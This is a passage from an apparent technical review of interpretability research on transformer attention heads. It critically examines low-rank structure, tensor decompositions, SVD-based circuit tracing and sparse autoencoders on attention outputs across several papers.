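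A consequence of the architecture can be mistaken for a discovery about a particular head. O'Desky (2026) gives an example in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*. Migliarini had studied a GPT-2 head with "self-suppressing" behaviour. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part. Migliarini found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues of $S$ (by absolute size) were negative, and suggested that these caused the behaviour. O'Desky then checked all 9,512 heads of fourteen language models and found that $S$ had exactly $d_{\text{head}}$ positive and $d_{\text{head}}$ negative eigenvalues in every head.

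A short identity explains why:

$$x^\top S x = (W_Q x)\cdot(W_K x) = \tfrac14 \lVert (W_Q + W_K)x \rVert^2 - \tfrac14 \lVert (W_Q - W_K)x \rVert^2.$$

The first square contributes $d_{\text{head}}$ positive eigenvalues and the second contributes $d_{\text{head}}$ negative ones, provided that the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together are linearly independent. Almost all weights meet this condition if the head dimension is at most half the dimension of the residual stream. So the number of negative eigenvalues can't explain why one head behaves differently from another, although their sizes might.

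### How quickly one head's singular values fall

A matrix of rank 64 can still be close to a matrix of much lower rank, if a few of its singular values are far larger than the rest. O'Desky measures this with the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4},$$

which is 1 for a single rank-one term and $d_{\text{head}}$ when all the singular values are equal. Over the 9,512 heads its median is 48.5, and fewer than 1% of heads have a ratio below 2. Just over half of these heads have 128 dimensions and the rest have 64 or 80, so equal singular values in every head would have given a median of 128. Random Gaussian weights would have given about 120.

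Trained heads therefore concentrate their weight only moderately. In a head with a ratio of 48.5, the largest singular value can account for at most 14% of the sum of squares, so an explanation that used only the first one or two terms of the SVD would leave out most of the matrix.

This makes O'Desky's main empirical result easy to misread. According to the abstract, the "profiles" of trained heads accumulate near the profiles of rank-one forms. A profile summarizes a matrix with four numbers that add up to one. After scaling $W_{QK}$ so that its squared entries sum to one, the first number, $a$, is the sum of the squared entries of its antisymmetric part. The other three come from listing the positive eigenvalues of $S$ and the absolute values of the negative ones, each in decreasing order, and comparing the lists entry by entry. The number $b$ measures how much the two lists have in common,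 $c$ how far the positive list exceeds the negative one, and $d$ the reverse.

For a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$, where $t$ is the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$, the profile is

$$(a,b,c,d) = \left(\tfrac{1-t^2}{2},\ \tfrac{1-t^2}{2},\ t^2,\ 0\right) \quad \text{for } t \ge 0,$$

with the last two entries swapped when $t$ is negative. In thirteen of the fourteen models, the trained heads lie close to this family of profiles. OPT-350m is the exception.

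High-rank matrices can also lie on the rank-one family. Placing a copy of the same $uv^\top$ in each of 64 mutually perpendicular planes and adding the copies gives a matrix with rank 64 and 64 equal singular values, but the same profile as a single copy. Randomly initialised heads also lie on the family, close to its midpoint. O'Desky states that trained heads are "far from rank one" and that low rank does not explain the accumulation. A theorem in the paper partly explains it. The profile of a large symmetric matrix approaches a projection of the rank-one family whenever the matrix's positive and negative eigenvalues follow the same distribution up to a scale factor. The eigenvalues of trained heads roughly meet this condition, with a median relative error of 13%.

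The profile helps classify heads. In 57% of them, the positive eigenvalues of $S$ clearly outweigh the negative ones, which tends to give a vector a positive score against itself. In 14%, the negative eigenvalues clearly outweigh the positive ones. But we can't tell from the profile how many terms a head needs. In the two models with rotary encoding, the analysis also covers only the matrix for a token distance of zero.

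### Heads that share directions

Cordonnier and colleagues first examined BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 12 heads of 64 dimensions in each layer. They found that the individual heads' query-key matrices were "not low rank on average". But when they concatenated the heads' queries into one matrix and the keys into another, then multiplied the two, a third of the dimensions captured almost all of the product's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). They concluded that the heads learn to focus on the same subspaces.

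That inference is weaker than it looks. Multiplying the concatenated matrices adds up the query-key matrices of the 12 heads, so the result no longer distinguishes between heads. Much of the contrast between one head and the whole layer also appears with random weights, because it comes from multiplying large square matrices. A single random head has nearly equal singular values, whereas the product of two independent random 768 × 768 matrices has about 87% of its energy in a third of its dimensions. The figure for trained BERT may well be higher.

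Fitting a CP decomposition to the stacked query-key matrices is a better test because it keeps the heads separate. Cordonnier and colleagues did this for several trained models. They fine-tuned BERT-base on each task of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, then replaced every attention layer with its decomposition and fine-tuned the model again. For DeiT-B, an image classifier, they replaced the layers without further training.

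In *TensorLLM*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) stacked each head's $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O^\top$ into a tensor. They then fitted a Tucker decomposition in which all the heads of a layer share their factor matrices but each head has its own core. They used no training data and changed one layer at a time.

Klein and colleagues decomposed the weights of vision transformers and then retrained them. In their language-model experiments, they instead trained models from scratch with attention layers already in Tucker form.

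The table gives some of the results. The BERT and DeiT rows come from Cordonnier and colleagues, the GPT-J rows from Gu and colleagues, and the last four rows from Klein and colleagues. Scores in parentheses are for the same model with ordinary attention.

| Model | Terms or ranks kept | Attention weights kept | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 384 of 768 CP terms | 1/2 of query and key weights | GLUE average 82.5 (83.0) |
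| BERT-base | 256 CP terms | 1/3 of query and key weights | GLUE average 81.7 (83.0) |
| BERT-base | 128 CP terms | 1/6 of query and key weights | GLUE average 77.6 (83.0) |
| DeiT-B | 384 of 768 CP terms | 1/2 of query and key weights | ImageNet accuracy 81.3% (81.7%) |
| DeiT-B | 256 CP terms | 1/3 of query and key weights | ImageNet accuracy 80.7% (81.7%) |
| GPT-J, one layer | not reported | 1/247 of that layer | HotPotQA accuracy 20.2% (19.6%) |
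| GPT-J, one layer | not reported | 1/47 of that layer | WikidataQA accuracy 68.8% (51.8%) |
| GPT-2 | Tucker (8, 128, 128) | 28% | validation loss 2.868 (2.861) |
| GPT-2 | Tucker (8, 64, 64) | 11% | validation loss 2.950 (2.861) |
| Llama-style, 1 billion parameters | Tucker (32, 128, 128) | 13% | validation loss 2.65 (2.55) |
| Llama-style, 1 billion parameters | Tucker (32, 64, 64) | 5% | validation loss 2.69 (2.55) |

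The CP results come closest to testing whether trained heads share terms, but they don't settle the question. The 256 terms for 12 heads average about 21 per head, and keeping the 21 largest singular terms of each head separately would give a CP decomposition of about the same size with no sharing. The good scores could therefore come from dropping weak directions within heads, from overlap between heads, or from both. Separating the two effects would require comparing shared terms with the same number of unshared ones. For trained models, Cordonnier and colleagues compare the decomposed version only with the original.

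Letting attention heads share query-key dimensions, instead of dividing the dimensions among them, helps when a model is trained that way from scratch. A translation model with 8 heads and 512 query-key dimensions in total scored 27.40 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. With 128 dimensions divided among the heads it scored 26.89, and with 128 dimensions shared by all heads it scored 27.40 again. Some of the gain may come from having larger heads, because each head can use all 128 dimensions when they are shared but only 16 when they are divided.

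How much the heads overlap seems to depend on the model. When Cordonnier and colleagues kept 384 terms, ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses one attention layer at every depth, fell from 85.3 to 77.9 on GLUE, while BERT-base lost half a point. They suspect that reusing the layer forces its heads to use different projections.

The GPT-J results look the most impressive but provide the least evidence of shared structure. The 247-fold compression applies to one of the model's 28 layers, on one dataset, and Gu and colleagues found that the best settings vary by dataset. If accuracy holds up after almost all of a layer's attention weights are removed, a likely explanation is that performance on that dataset hardly depends on the layer. The compressed models also behave differently from the originals. On HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset, compression raised Llama 2's accuracy from 16.5%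 to 18.4% but also raised its loss on the correct answer from 3.15 to 9.80. Gu and colleagues see compression as a way to remove noise from the weights, so they want accuracy to improve. For someone trying to explain the original model, a large change in behaviour counts against the decomposition, even if it is an improvement.

*TensorLLM* stacks the separate query and key matrices and gives all the heads one shared factor for the coordinates inside a head. Those coordinates are arbitrary, so changing the basis in a single head would change the tensor, and could change the ranks needed to represent it, without changing the function the model computes. The other two papers avoid this problem by stacking the products of the query and key matrices.

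The Tucker models show that a language model can do nearly as well with much more constrained attention weights. In the first GPT-2 variant in the table, all the heads compute their queries from the same 128 of 768 dimensions, and their keys from another 128. (The GPT-2 figures are for the version without rotary encoding, where these ranks raise the loss by 0.007. With rotary encoding, they raise it by 0.05.) But each head's query-key matrix can have a rank of up to 128, twice the normal limit for GPT-2, so low rank across heads doesn't require lower rank within each head.

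But training a model in a compact format doesn't show that ordinary models have that structure. Klein and colleagues found more direct evidence in a normally trained GPT-2, where the singular values fell off in a similar way for queries, keys, values and outputs. The head index appears to compress less well. In the billion-parameter model, they kept a head rank of 32 for 32 heads, so all the savings came from the query, key, value and output dimensions. In vision transformers, they found that cutting the head rank to 2 or below was a worse way to save parameters than reducing the other ranks.

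None of the three papers shows that a factor is interpretable. They report sizes, speeds and test scores, but don't examine which tokens a factor responds to or how removing it changes the model's behaviour. Gu and colleagues call their approach interpretable, but they mean that its design follows an intuition about how heads divide their work. The CP terms of Cordonnier and colleagues would have been the natural choice to examine, since a Tucker decomposition doesn't single out individual directions.

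### Outputs that fill part of the residual stream

A different kind of low rank concerns activations, and here the evidence comes from research on sparse dictionaries. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million vectors at each of several sites in a model, subtracted the mean, and computed their singular values. They then calculated the effective rank,

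$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Like the participation ratio, the effective rank equals the number of singular values when they are all the same. Otherwise it gives more weight to the small ones than the participation ratio does. For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 3.4 and the participation ratio is 1.8, so one can't compare the figures of Wang and colleagues with O'Desky's.

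The outputs of attention layers had an effective rank of around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention output had an effective rank of about 2,500 out of 4,096 dimensions. Another experiment tested how many of these directions the model needs by replacing the attention output with its projection onto the strongest ones. Keeping 39.1% of the dimensions was enough to undo over 99% of the damage caused by deleting the output altogether, compared with 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

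The gap between attention and MLP outputs appears in every model for which the paper gives figures, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The gap between attention outputs and the residual stream is less consistent. On computer code, the residual stream of Qwen3 8B had an effective rank of 2,000, lower than the 2,410 for its attention outputs.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues split the variance of the output along each direction into two factors: how much the heads' results vary along the corresponding direction before the output matrix $W_O$, and how much $W_O$ amplifies or suppresses it. They found that $W_O$ compresses the results into a smaller space. Their informal explanation is attention superposition. In an ordinary layer, the head dimensions add up to the size of the residual stream, so if two heads write to overlapping subspaces, some directions must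 go unused. The low rank would therefore support the idea that heads share directions on the output side, but it would also result if every head wrote strongly to only part of its own subspace, without any overlap. The measurement doesn't involve the query-key matrices, so it gives no information about them.

#### Dead features

As a result, the sparse dictionaries that autoencoders learned from attention outputs had many more dead features than those learned from the residual stream. Wang and colleagues define a feature as dead if it never becomes active in 10 million tokens. Dead features take up memory and contribute nothing. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 features and 64 active per token, 76% of features were dead for attention outputs, compared with 0.06% for the residual stream.

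An autoencoder normally starts from random directions spread over the whole space. If the activations mostly occupy part of that space, many of the initial directions match them poorly and may never win a place among the active features. Wang and colleagues' remedy, active subspace initialisation, takes three steps before training:

1. Compute the singular vectors of a sample of activations and keep the strongest (768 of 4,096 in most of their experiments).
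2. Project the autoencoder's random starting directions onto the subspace these span.
3. Set the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder.

Training then proceeds as usual, and the features can leave the subspace. For a top-k autoencoder with 32,768 features and 50 active per token, the average number of dead features fell from 16,144 to 4, and the reconstruction error fell from 0.334 to 0.317. Starting from a random subspace of the same size made the results worse, so the improvement depends on choosing the right subspace.

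With a million features, the new initialisation and a change of optimiser together cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%. Standard optimisers keep a running average of past gradients for every parameter. This average goes stale while a feature is inactive, which can produce a badly sized update when the feature becomes active again. Wang and colleagues switched to SparseAdam, which updates only the active features. Without SparseAdam, the new initialisation left many features dead at this scale, more than an older remedy that adds a penalty for inactivity. It still gave better reconstruction than the older remedy, so the number of dead features is an imperfect guide to a dictionary's quality.

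Low rank probably isn't the whole explanation for dead features. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two but say that the causal mechanism is unresolved. In their data, the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has almost the same effective rank at layer 15 (3,611) as at layer 23 (3,634), but autoencoders with 32,768 features and 32 active per token had 46% dead features at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23. The remedy also did little for autoencoders that begin training with many active features and gradually reduce the number, because the directions drift out of the subspace in the early phase.

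Reviving features didn't make them easier to interpret. In a blind rating of 50 randomly chosen features from each kind of autoencoder, 17 from the new method and 18 from the standard one received the top score for a clear and consistent pattern. Eight in each group had no discernible pattern. The new method therefore provides many more usable features of about the same quality.

The dictionaries suffered from ignoring the shape of the data, but fixing the dead features took only one SVD before training and, for the largest dictionaries, a different optimiser. The repaired method was still a sparse autoencoder trained on one vector at a time, so the dead features do not show that dictionaries are the wrong tool for attention. The SVD-based initialisation also helped Lorsa, a sparse dictionary that includes its own attention step.

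The result doesn't favour a short list of tensor terms either. Sixty per cent of 4,096 dimensions is still about 2,500, and even the 39.1% that preserves the model's loss is about 1,600. The dimension of a subspace also doesn't limit the number of superposed features in it. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to a million features on these same outputs. Methods of either family can take advantage of the smaller search space that low-rank outputs offer.

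### Patterns over the tokens of one text

The last meaning of low rank comes from research on efficiency. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a head's attention pattern is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. If the pattern is close to a matrix of much lower rank, a model can save time by working with a compressed version. Wang and colleagues list this among the older notions of low rank in attention and distinguish it from their own.

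Before softmax, the matrix of scores for a head with 64 dimensions has a rank of at most 64, however long the text, because each score is the dot product of two vectors with 64 entries. Softmax removes that limit by exponentiating every score. In a causal model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the attention pattern after softmax has zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers on it. Any such matrix has full rank, so the pattern can be only approximately low-rank.

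Whether an attention pattern is low rank has little to do with how complicated the head is. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token has a pattern close to rank one on every text, even if its query-key matrix has rank 64. A head that always attends one token back follows an equally simple rule, but on 1,000 tokens its pattern has 999 singular values of similar size. A pattern's singular vectors have one entry per token position in a particular text, and a new text has a different set. They aren't directions in the residual stream, so they can't serve as features.

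## Matrix decompositions of a single head

The singular values of most trained heads are spread over dozens of directions, so no short list of SVD terms reproduces a head's whole query-key matrix. A short list may still explain one score. For destination token $t$ and source token $s$, the $k$-th singular direction contributes

$$c_k = \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_t)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

to the attention score. This is close to zero if either token has almost no component along its side of the pair, however large $\sigma_k$ is. A head could therefore use all 64 of its directions over a large body of text but only a few of them on any one pair of tokens.

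### A few terms per score

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, tested this idea on GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. To decide which terms matter, they treated the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise and the rest as signal. For example, if the terms of a score are 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four sum to −1 and are noise, so 9 and 5 are the signal. The signal usually had 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often just two or three.

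That count is weaker evidence than it seems. If the 64 terms were random numbers, as likely to be negative as positive, a few would still be large by chance, and removing about three would typically bring a positive total down to zero. The signal would then be classified as sparse under the rule, even though the terms had no structure.

The match between the number of terms and what each head does is more telling. Head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) attends to the previous token and mostly uses a single term. Head 3.0 uses many terms because it attends to earlier copies of the current token, which requires comparing the two tokens in full. Each head also tended to use the same terms from prompt to prompt, but some consistency was to be expected because the prompts came from only 15 templates.

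The terms that matter on a given input need not have large singular values. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Attention* that softmax ignores a term, however large its singular value, if every token has the same component along $v_k$. They therefore rank directions by $\sigma_k$ times the geometric mean of two variances, which measure how much real tokens differ along $u_k$ and along $v_k$. In Llama 2 7B, dropping the low-ranked directions from four layers that the method flagged as redundant raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 5.47 to 5.58. Doing the same in four other layers raised it to 8.11.

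However, the ranking can miss terms that affect attention. If the source tokens differ along $v_k$ but all destination tokens have the same nonzero component along $u_k$, the term makes every query favour the same source tokens. This changes the attention pattern, but the term's score in the ranking is zero. Heads often do something like this when they put most of their attention on the first token of a text by default.

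### Tracing a circuit in GPT-2

Franco and Crovella used the signal terms to find out which earlier heads cause a later head to attend where it does. Their test case was the indirect-object task. The model reads, for example, that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then handed a drink to someone, and it has to continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier researchers had already mapped the heads responsible, including "name movers" that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. The trace works backwards from three of these:

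1. Take a case where the head puts more than half of its attention on one source token.
2. Find the signal terms. Their $u_k$ span a small subspace at the destination token, and their $v_k$ span another at the source token.
3. Project what each earlier head wrote at those two tokens onto these subspaces, weighting each direction by $\sqrt{\sigma_k}$.
4. Keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies 70% of the total, and repeat the procedure from each of them.

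Step 3 matters most because nearly every earlier head writes something into the 64 dimensions that a later head reads, so a trace that used all the terms was too noisy to be usable. With only the signal terms, a few earlier heads stood out, such as head 8.6, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name. After filtering to the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to the known circuit, and the trace contained 69% of that circuit. Some of the extra heads may also belong to the circuit, since the known version may be incomplete.

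Interventions gave better evidence that the connections matter. Franco and Crovella subtracted the signal one head sends to another from the residual stream, which typically changed the vector's length by less than 1%. With some exceptions, this made the model worse at the task, and adding the signal a second time made it better. The traces left out the MLP layers and all cases where a head attended to the first token.

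### From scores to attention weights

The raw score is not quite the right thing to decompose, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, developed a method known as ACC that takes this into account. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the relative attention on source token $s$, among $n$ tokens, as

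$$\text{score}(t,s) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r \ne s}\text{score}(t,r).$$

Any constant added to all the scores cancels, and the SVD still splits the expression into one term per direction. Relative attention is positive whenever the token gets more than an equal share of attention. But it compares the token with the average of its competitors, whereas the strongest competitor dominates the softmax. A token with a score of 2 has a relative attention of 5 whether its two competitors score −3 and −3 or 4 and −10, but its attention weight is 0.99 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

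The successor, ACC++, works with the attention weight itself. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, first split the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components, then split each output along the head's singular directions. Each pair of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A gradient-based method estimates how much each candidate adds to the attention weight. The algorithm then removes candidates, starting with the highest estimate and recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become the connections in the circuit.

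ACC++ requires one run of the model and no altered prompts. For models with rotary encoding, it applies the positional rotation to the token vectors, so each head keeps a single query-key matrix. The singular directions therefore describe the rotated vectors rather than the original residual stream.

The circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. On the indirect-object task, the average circuit in Gemma 2 2B shrank from 7,086 connections to 215, and in GPT-2 small from 639 to 154. Most signals used just one singular direction.

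Franco and colleagues also asked a language model to describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, then tested whether the description could be used to tell those texts from random ones. The descriptions did better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Beating chance is a lenient standard, since a vague description can do it. The median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 respectively, compared with 0.76 in an earlier study of sparse autoencoder features.

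Name mover 9.9 is the clearest example of what the signals add to a list of heads. GPT-2 small uses this head whether the right answer is the first or second of the two names, but the head receives different signals in each case. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". This signal can't mark the answer when it is the first name, and in that case the signals reflect more general cues about sentence structure. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same heads but partly different signals for translations of the same prompt.

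ACC++ circuits do include MLP layers as sources of signals, but the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write them.

### Do singular vectors match features?

This kind of tracing relies on singular vectors lining up with the features a head responds to. They may not line up, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another and features may overlap.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) argue that training removes much of the overlap. They assume that a token's vector is a sum of features and that a head attends to a pair of tokens because of specific features in each. They extend the toy model from *Toy Models of Superposition* by adding one attention head and training the two together, so that the features and the head's weights can adapt to each other.

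Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs of opposites. After the head was trained to attend whenever the query token had feature 0 and the key token had feature 1, its query-key matrix had one large singular value, whose left and right singular vectors matched those two features. The two features also became perpendicular to the other 18. In a larger run, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all 20 pairs matched singular vectors, and the more important pairs had larger singular values.

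A theorem covers the case of a single pair. If $w_i$ are the features that can occur in the query token and $w_1$ is the one that matters, the trained matrix has rank one and its left singular vector is proportional to

$$G^{-1} w_1, \qquad G = \sum_i w_i w_i^\top.$$

The same holds on the key side. When the features are spread evenly in all directions, $G$ is a multiple of the identity and the match is exact, even if the features overlap, as three features at 120 degrees in a plane do.

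When features are spread unevenly, the singular vector differs from the direction of the feature the head detects. Take $a=(1,0)$ and $c=(0.6,0.8)$ as the only two features. For a head that should respond to $a$ alone, the singular vector is $(0.8,-0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $c$ but 37 degrees from $a$. The head reads along the direction that best distinguishes $a$ from $c$, which differs from the direction in which the model stores $a$. Treating the singular vector as the feature itself would therefore give the wrong direction for $a$, even though the vector detects $a$ correctly.

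With several pairs, the features themselves have to be nearly orthogonal. The paper attributes this to training, which penalises the errors that overlapping features cause. It includes a proof, for a model similar to the one it studies, that if the head's weights stay fixed while the features adjust, the best arrangement makes the relevant features orthogonal.

I think this answers the objection for one head but not for a whole model. If the 40 relevant features in the larger run are perpendicular to each other and to everything else, the other 60 have to share 10 dimensions. That is acceptable when no other head needs those 60. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads that read a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and if each head needed even ten features of its own, there wouldn't be enough perpendicular directions for all 1,440. The features in the toy model also occur independently of one another,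 unlike "is a name" and "is the name of a relative".

The paper acknowledges that it studies only one head. It also reports that when a head has more relevant features than dimensions, the less important features seem to share a pair of singular vectors, though most singular vectors still match a feature.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the authors tested a consequence of alignment instead. If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should account for the relative attention. They measured sparsity as

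$$S = \frac{\big(\tfrac1n \sum_k |c_k|\big)^2}{\tfrac1n \sum_k c_k^2},$$

which is 1 when all $n$ terms have the same size and $1/n$ when only one is nonzero. In Pythia 160M, for which saved copies exist from throughout training, $S$ fell as training went on for the heads involved in the indirect-object task. One to four terms were typically enough to reach the full relative attention. GPT-2 small gave similarly low counts for most of the heads tested. Some of the largest terms came from the smallest singular values, so low rank can't be the cause.

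In a control experiment, rotating the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values made the sparsity disappear, so not just any 64 numbers would look sparse. But the rotation produces a different matrix, which gives different scores. The control therefore shows that a trained head's directions fit its inputs better than random directions do, but not that the SVD gives a sparser account of the head than another way of splitting the same matrix, such as one with overlapping directions. Answering the objection requires that second comparison.

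The paper reports that some singular vectors are nearly identical in several heads. These vectors belong to what Franco and Crovella had called control signals, which make heads put their attention on the first token. This is direct evidence that heads share query-key directions, but these directions serve a routine function that many heads could be expected to have in common.

### Several functions inside one head

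Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used training to select singular directions. They computed the SVD of every query-key, output-value and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1, and trained only these weights. The loss penalised both the sum of the weights and departures from the model's original predictions, so that unneeded directions dropped out. Each output-value direction is also a pair of vectors, with the head reading along one and writing along the other. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses the same interpretation for CLIP, a model that links images and text.

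| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy (full model) | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.70 (0.79) | 0.77 |
| Gender of a pronoun | 3.2% | 0.75 (0.77) | 0.86 |
| Choosing a larger number | 4.8% | not applicable | 0.33 |

The low figure for the number task is hard to reconcile with the claim that pruning had minimal impact there. The percentages also need careful interpretation, because a direction with zero weight is removed only in the query-key matrices. In the other matrices, it carries the activations from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. This preserves the information the two prompts share, so the directions kept are largely those that distinguish the prompts, rather than all those the model needs to read the sentence.

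Ahmad and colleagues describe three directions in name mover head 9.6. The strongest has a value 20 to 25 times larger on the first token of the text than elsewhere. The seventh separates names, which average +3.5, from action words such as "went" and "gave", which average −4.4. The twenty-eighth responds to names, usually more strongly at their first mention. For example, "Kevin" scored 5.2 at its first mention and 2.1 at its second.

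The first of these functions is clearly distinct from the others. The seventh and twenty-eighth directions both respond to names, and they could be orthogonal parts of a single group of overlapping features. The method provides no way to check this because it adjusts the weight of each singular vector but not its direction. Ahmad and colleagues mention this limitation and add that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to meaningful subroutines.

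### Starting from a known feature

Contrastive covariance, the method of Lee and colleagues, avoids the SVD of the weights. It starts from a feature that the researcher already has in mind and looks for the part of a head's queries and keys that deals with it:

1. Collect many queries. For each, find one key that matches it on the chosen feature and one that doesn't, with everything else about the two keys the same on average.
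2. Average the outer product $q k^\top$ over the matching pairs and over the non-matching pairs, and subtract: $\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k_+^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q k_-^\top]$. Whatever doesn't depend on the match cancels.
3. Take the SVD of $\Delta C$, a matrix as wide as the head dimension. The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of squares is the estimated rank of the feature. The corresponding left vectors span its subspace among queries, and the right vectors its subspace among keys.

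Each feature has its own SVD, so the basis vectors within each feature's subspace are perpendicular, but the subspaces of different features can overlap. The matrix $\Delta C$ depends on the arbitrary coordinates inside a head. Changing these coordinates doesn't change its exact rank but does alter its singular values, so the 99% count could change.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic retrieval task where they knew the right answer. A single head received 16 items, each carrying a class label and two hidden codes, one of $r_1$ random signs and one of $r_2$. A "selector" vector contained the codes of one item, written in different directions, and the head had to attend to that item and output its label. With a head dimension of 8 or 16, the method recovered both ranks, $r_1$ and $r_2$, as long as their sum was less than the head dimension. Swapping two items' coordinates in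 the recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one item to the other.

When the codes needed more dimensions than the head had, the method stopped recovering the true ranks. The head had stored the codes in superposition, with parts of one interacting with parts of the other. It still solved most versions of the task almost perfectly, so task performance doesn't reveal the failure. Even when the head had enough dimensions, it represented each sign within a code as a separate unit, so what a researcher defines as one feature may be several in the model.

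In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues first studied heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. For each of five categories, such as fruits or vehicles, $\Delta C$ had rank one. This is less informative than it looks, because if the query doesn't depend on which items are in the list, $\Delta C$ for a single category is the average query times the difference between two average keys, which has rank one whatever the head does. However, swapping coordinates in the five directions together moved much, but not all, of the attention to an item of another category.

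The ranks are more informative in their other experiment, where the prompts place objects in labelled boxes and the model has to name the box that holds, for example, the jam. A model can find the answer by the object's position in the list or by its identity. The subspace for position usually had two or three dimensions, and the one for identity had nine or ten. Intervening on both moved most of the attention to another box. If these subspaces are real units, a decomposition into rank-one terms would split each one, and block terms would suit them better.

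The method also shows how much of the score remains unexplained, because the score splits exactly into a part from the position subspace, a part from the identity subspace and a remainder. In the example Lee and colleagues present, the remainder is visible on every box. Reducing it requires guessing another feature and building prompts to test that guess.

### Low-rank views of real heads

The studies so far chose a task and looked for heads that perform it. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) instead chose heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked at what those heads do across ordinary text. Their tool collects a head's queries, keys and outputs on the token pairs where the head has the largest effect, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to plot each set along its directions of greatest variance.

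The clearest success was a head known for measuring the width of a line of text. The plots showed three separate clusters. The first was the known behaviour, attention from one line break to the previous one. In the second, the head linked the parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and in the third, the parts of a long word. The clusters don't fully explain these behaviours. When the researchers varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit the plots had not shown.

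For a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, the same plots showed one shapeless cloud. Luger and colleagues made progress in interpreting the head's scores by using features from a sparse dictionary. The head seems to attend to whatever content the model has marked as relevant. Many different features carry such marks, and although they are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, the head's key matrix maps them close together. This is a problem for the idea that singular vectors match features, because a direction that responds equally to 16 perpendicular features can't have a cosine similarity above 0.25 with any of them.

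A third head was partly understandable from its geometry, but only once the researchers knew what to compare. In 98% of 185 test sentences that listed four cities of a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. After subtracting averages, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities are positively related (+0.17), so the head's matrices reverse the relationship. The pattern was much harder to see on ordinary text, partly because information that an earlier head had placed at a word like "a" sometimes drew this head's attention there.

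Luger and colleagues use PCA only to suggest hypotheses, because the directions in which activations vary most may have no effect on the score, and behaviours that look merged in a few dimensions may be separate in more. They also doubt that a sum of rank-one heads can approximate every real head. Some units of attention may have ranks of two to six, a range researchers have interpreted before, and others may need nearly the full head dimension.

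The three behaviours of the line-width head don't imply attention superposition. A neuron in an MLP layer writes along a single direction, so if it has several meanings, distinguishing them requires other neurons. A head can write each behaviour in a different direction, so its behaviours can be distinguished without other heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that some computations are spread over several heads, but as of May 2026 they had no confirmed example in a real language model.

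## Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs

A sparse dictionary can describe a whole attention layer without assuming that each head is a unit. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one autoencoder on the combined outputs of all the heads in a layer, then worked out which heads and tokens had activated each feature.

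### Dividing a feature by head and by token

Each head $h$ averages its values into a short vector $z_h$, which $W_O$ then maps to the width of the residual stream. Kissane and colleagues concatenated the $z_h$ from all heads in a layer, which gives a vector of 768 entries in GPT-2 small, and trained the autoencoder on that vector. They used the vectors from before $W_O$ because that step sums the heads' contributions, which can then no longer be separated.

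Let $w_i$ be the encoder direction of feature $i$, and $w_{i,h}$ the slice of it that reads head $h$. Leaving out biases, the number that enters the ReLU at token $t$ is

$$\sum_h w_{i,h}^\top z_h(t) = \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^{(h)}_{ts}\; w_{i,h}^\top W_V^{(h)} x_s,$$

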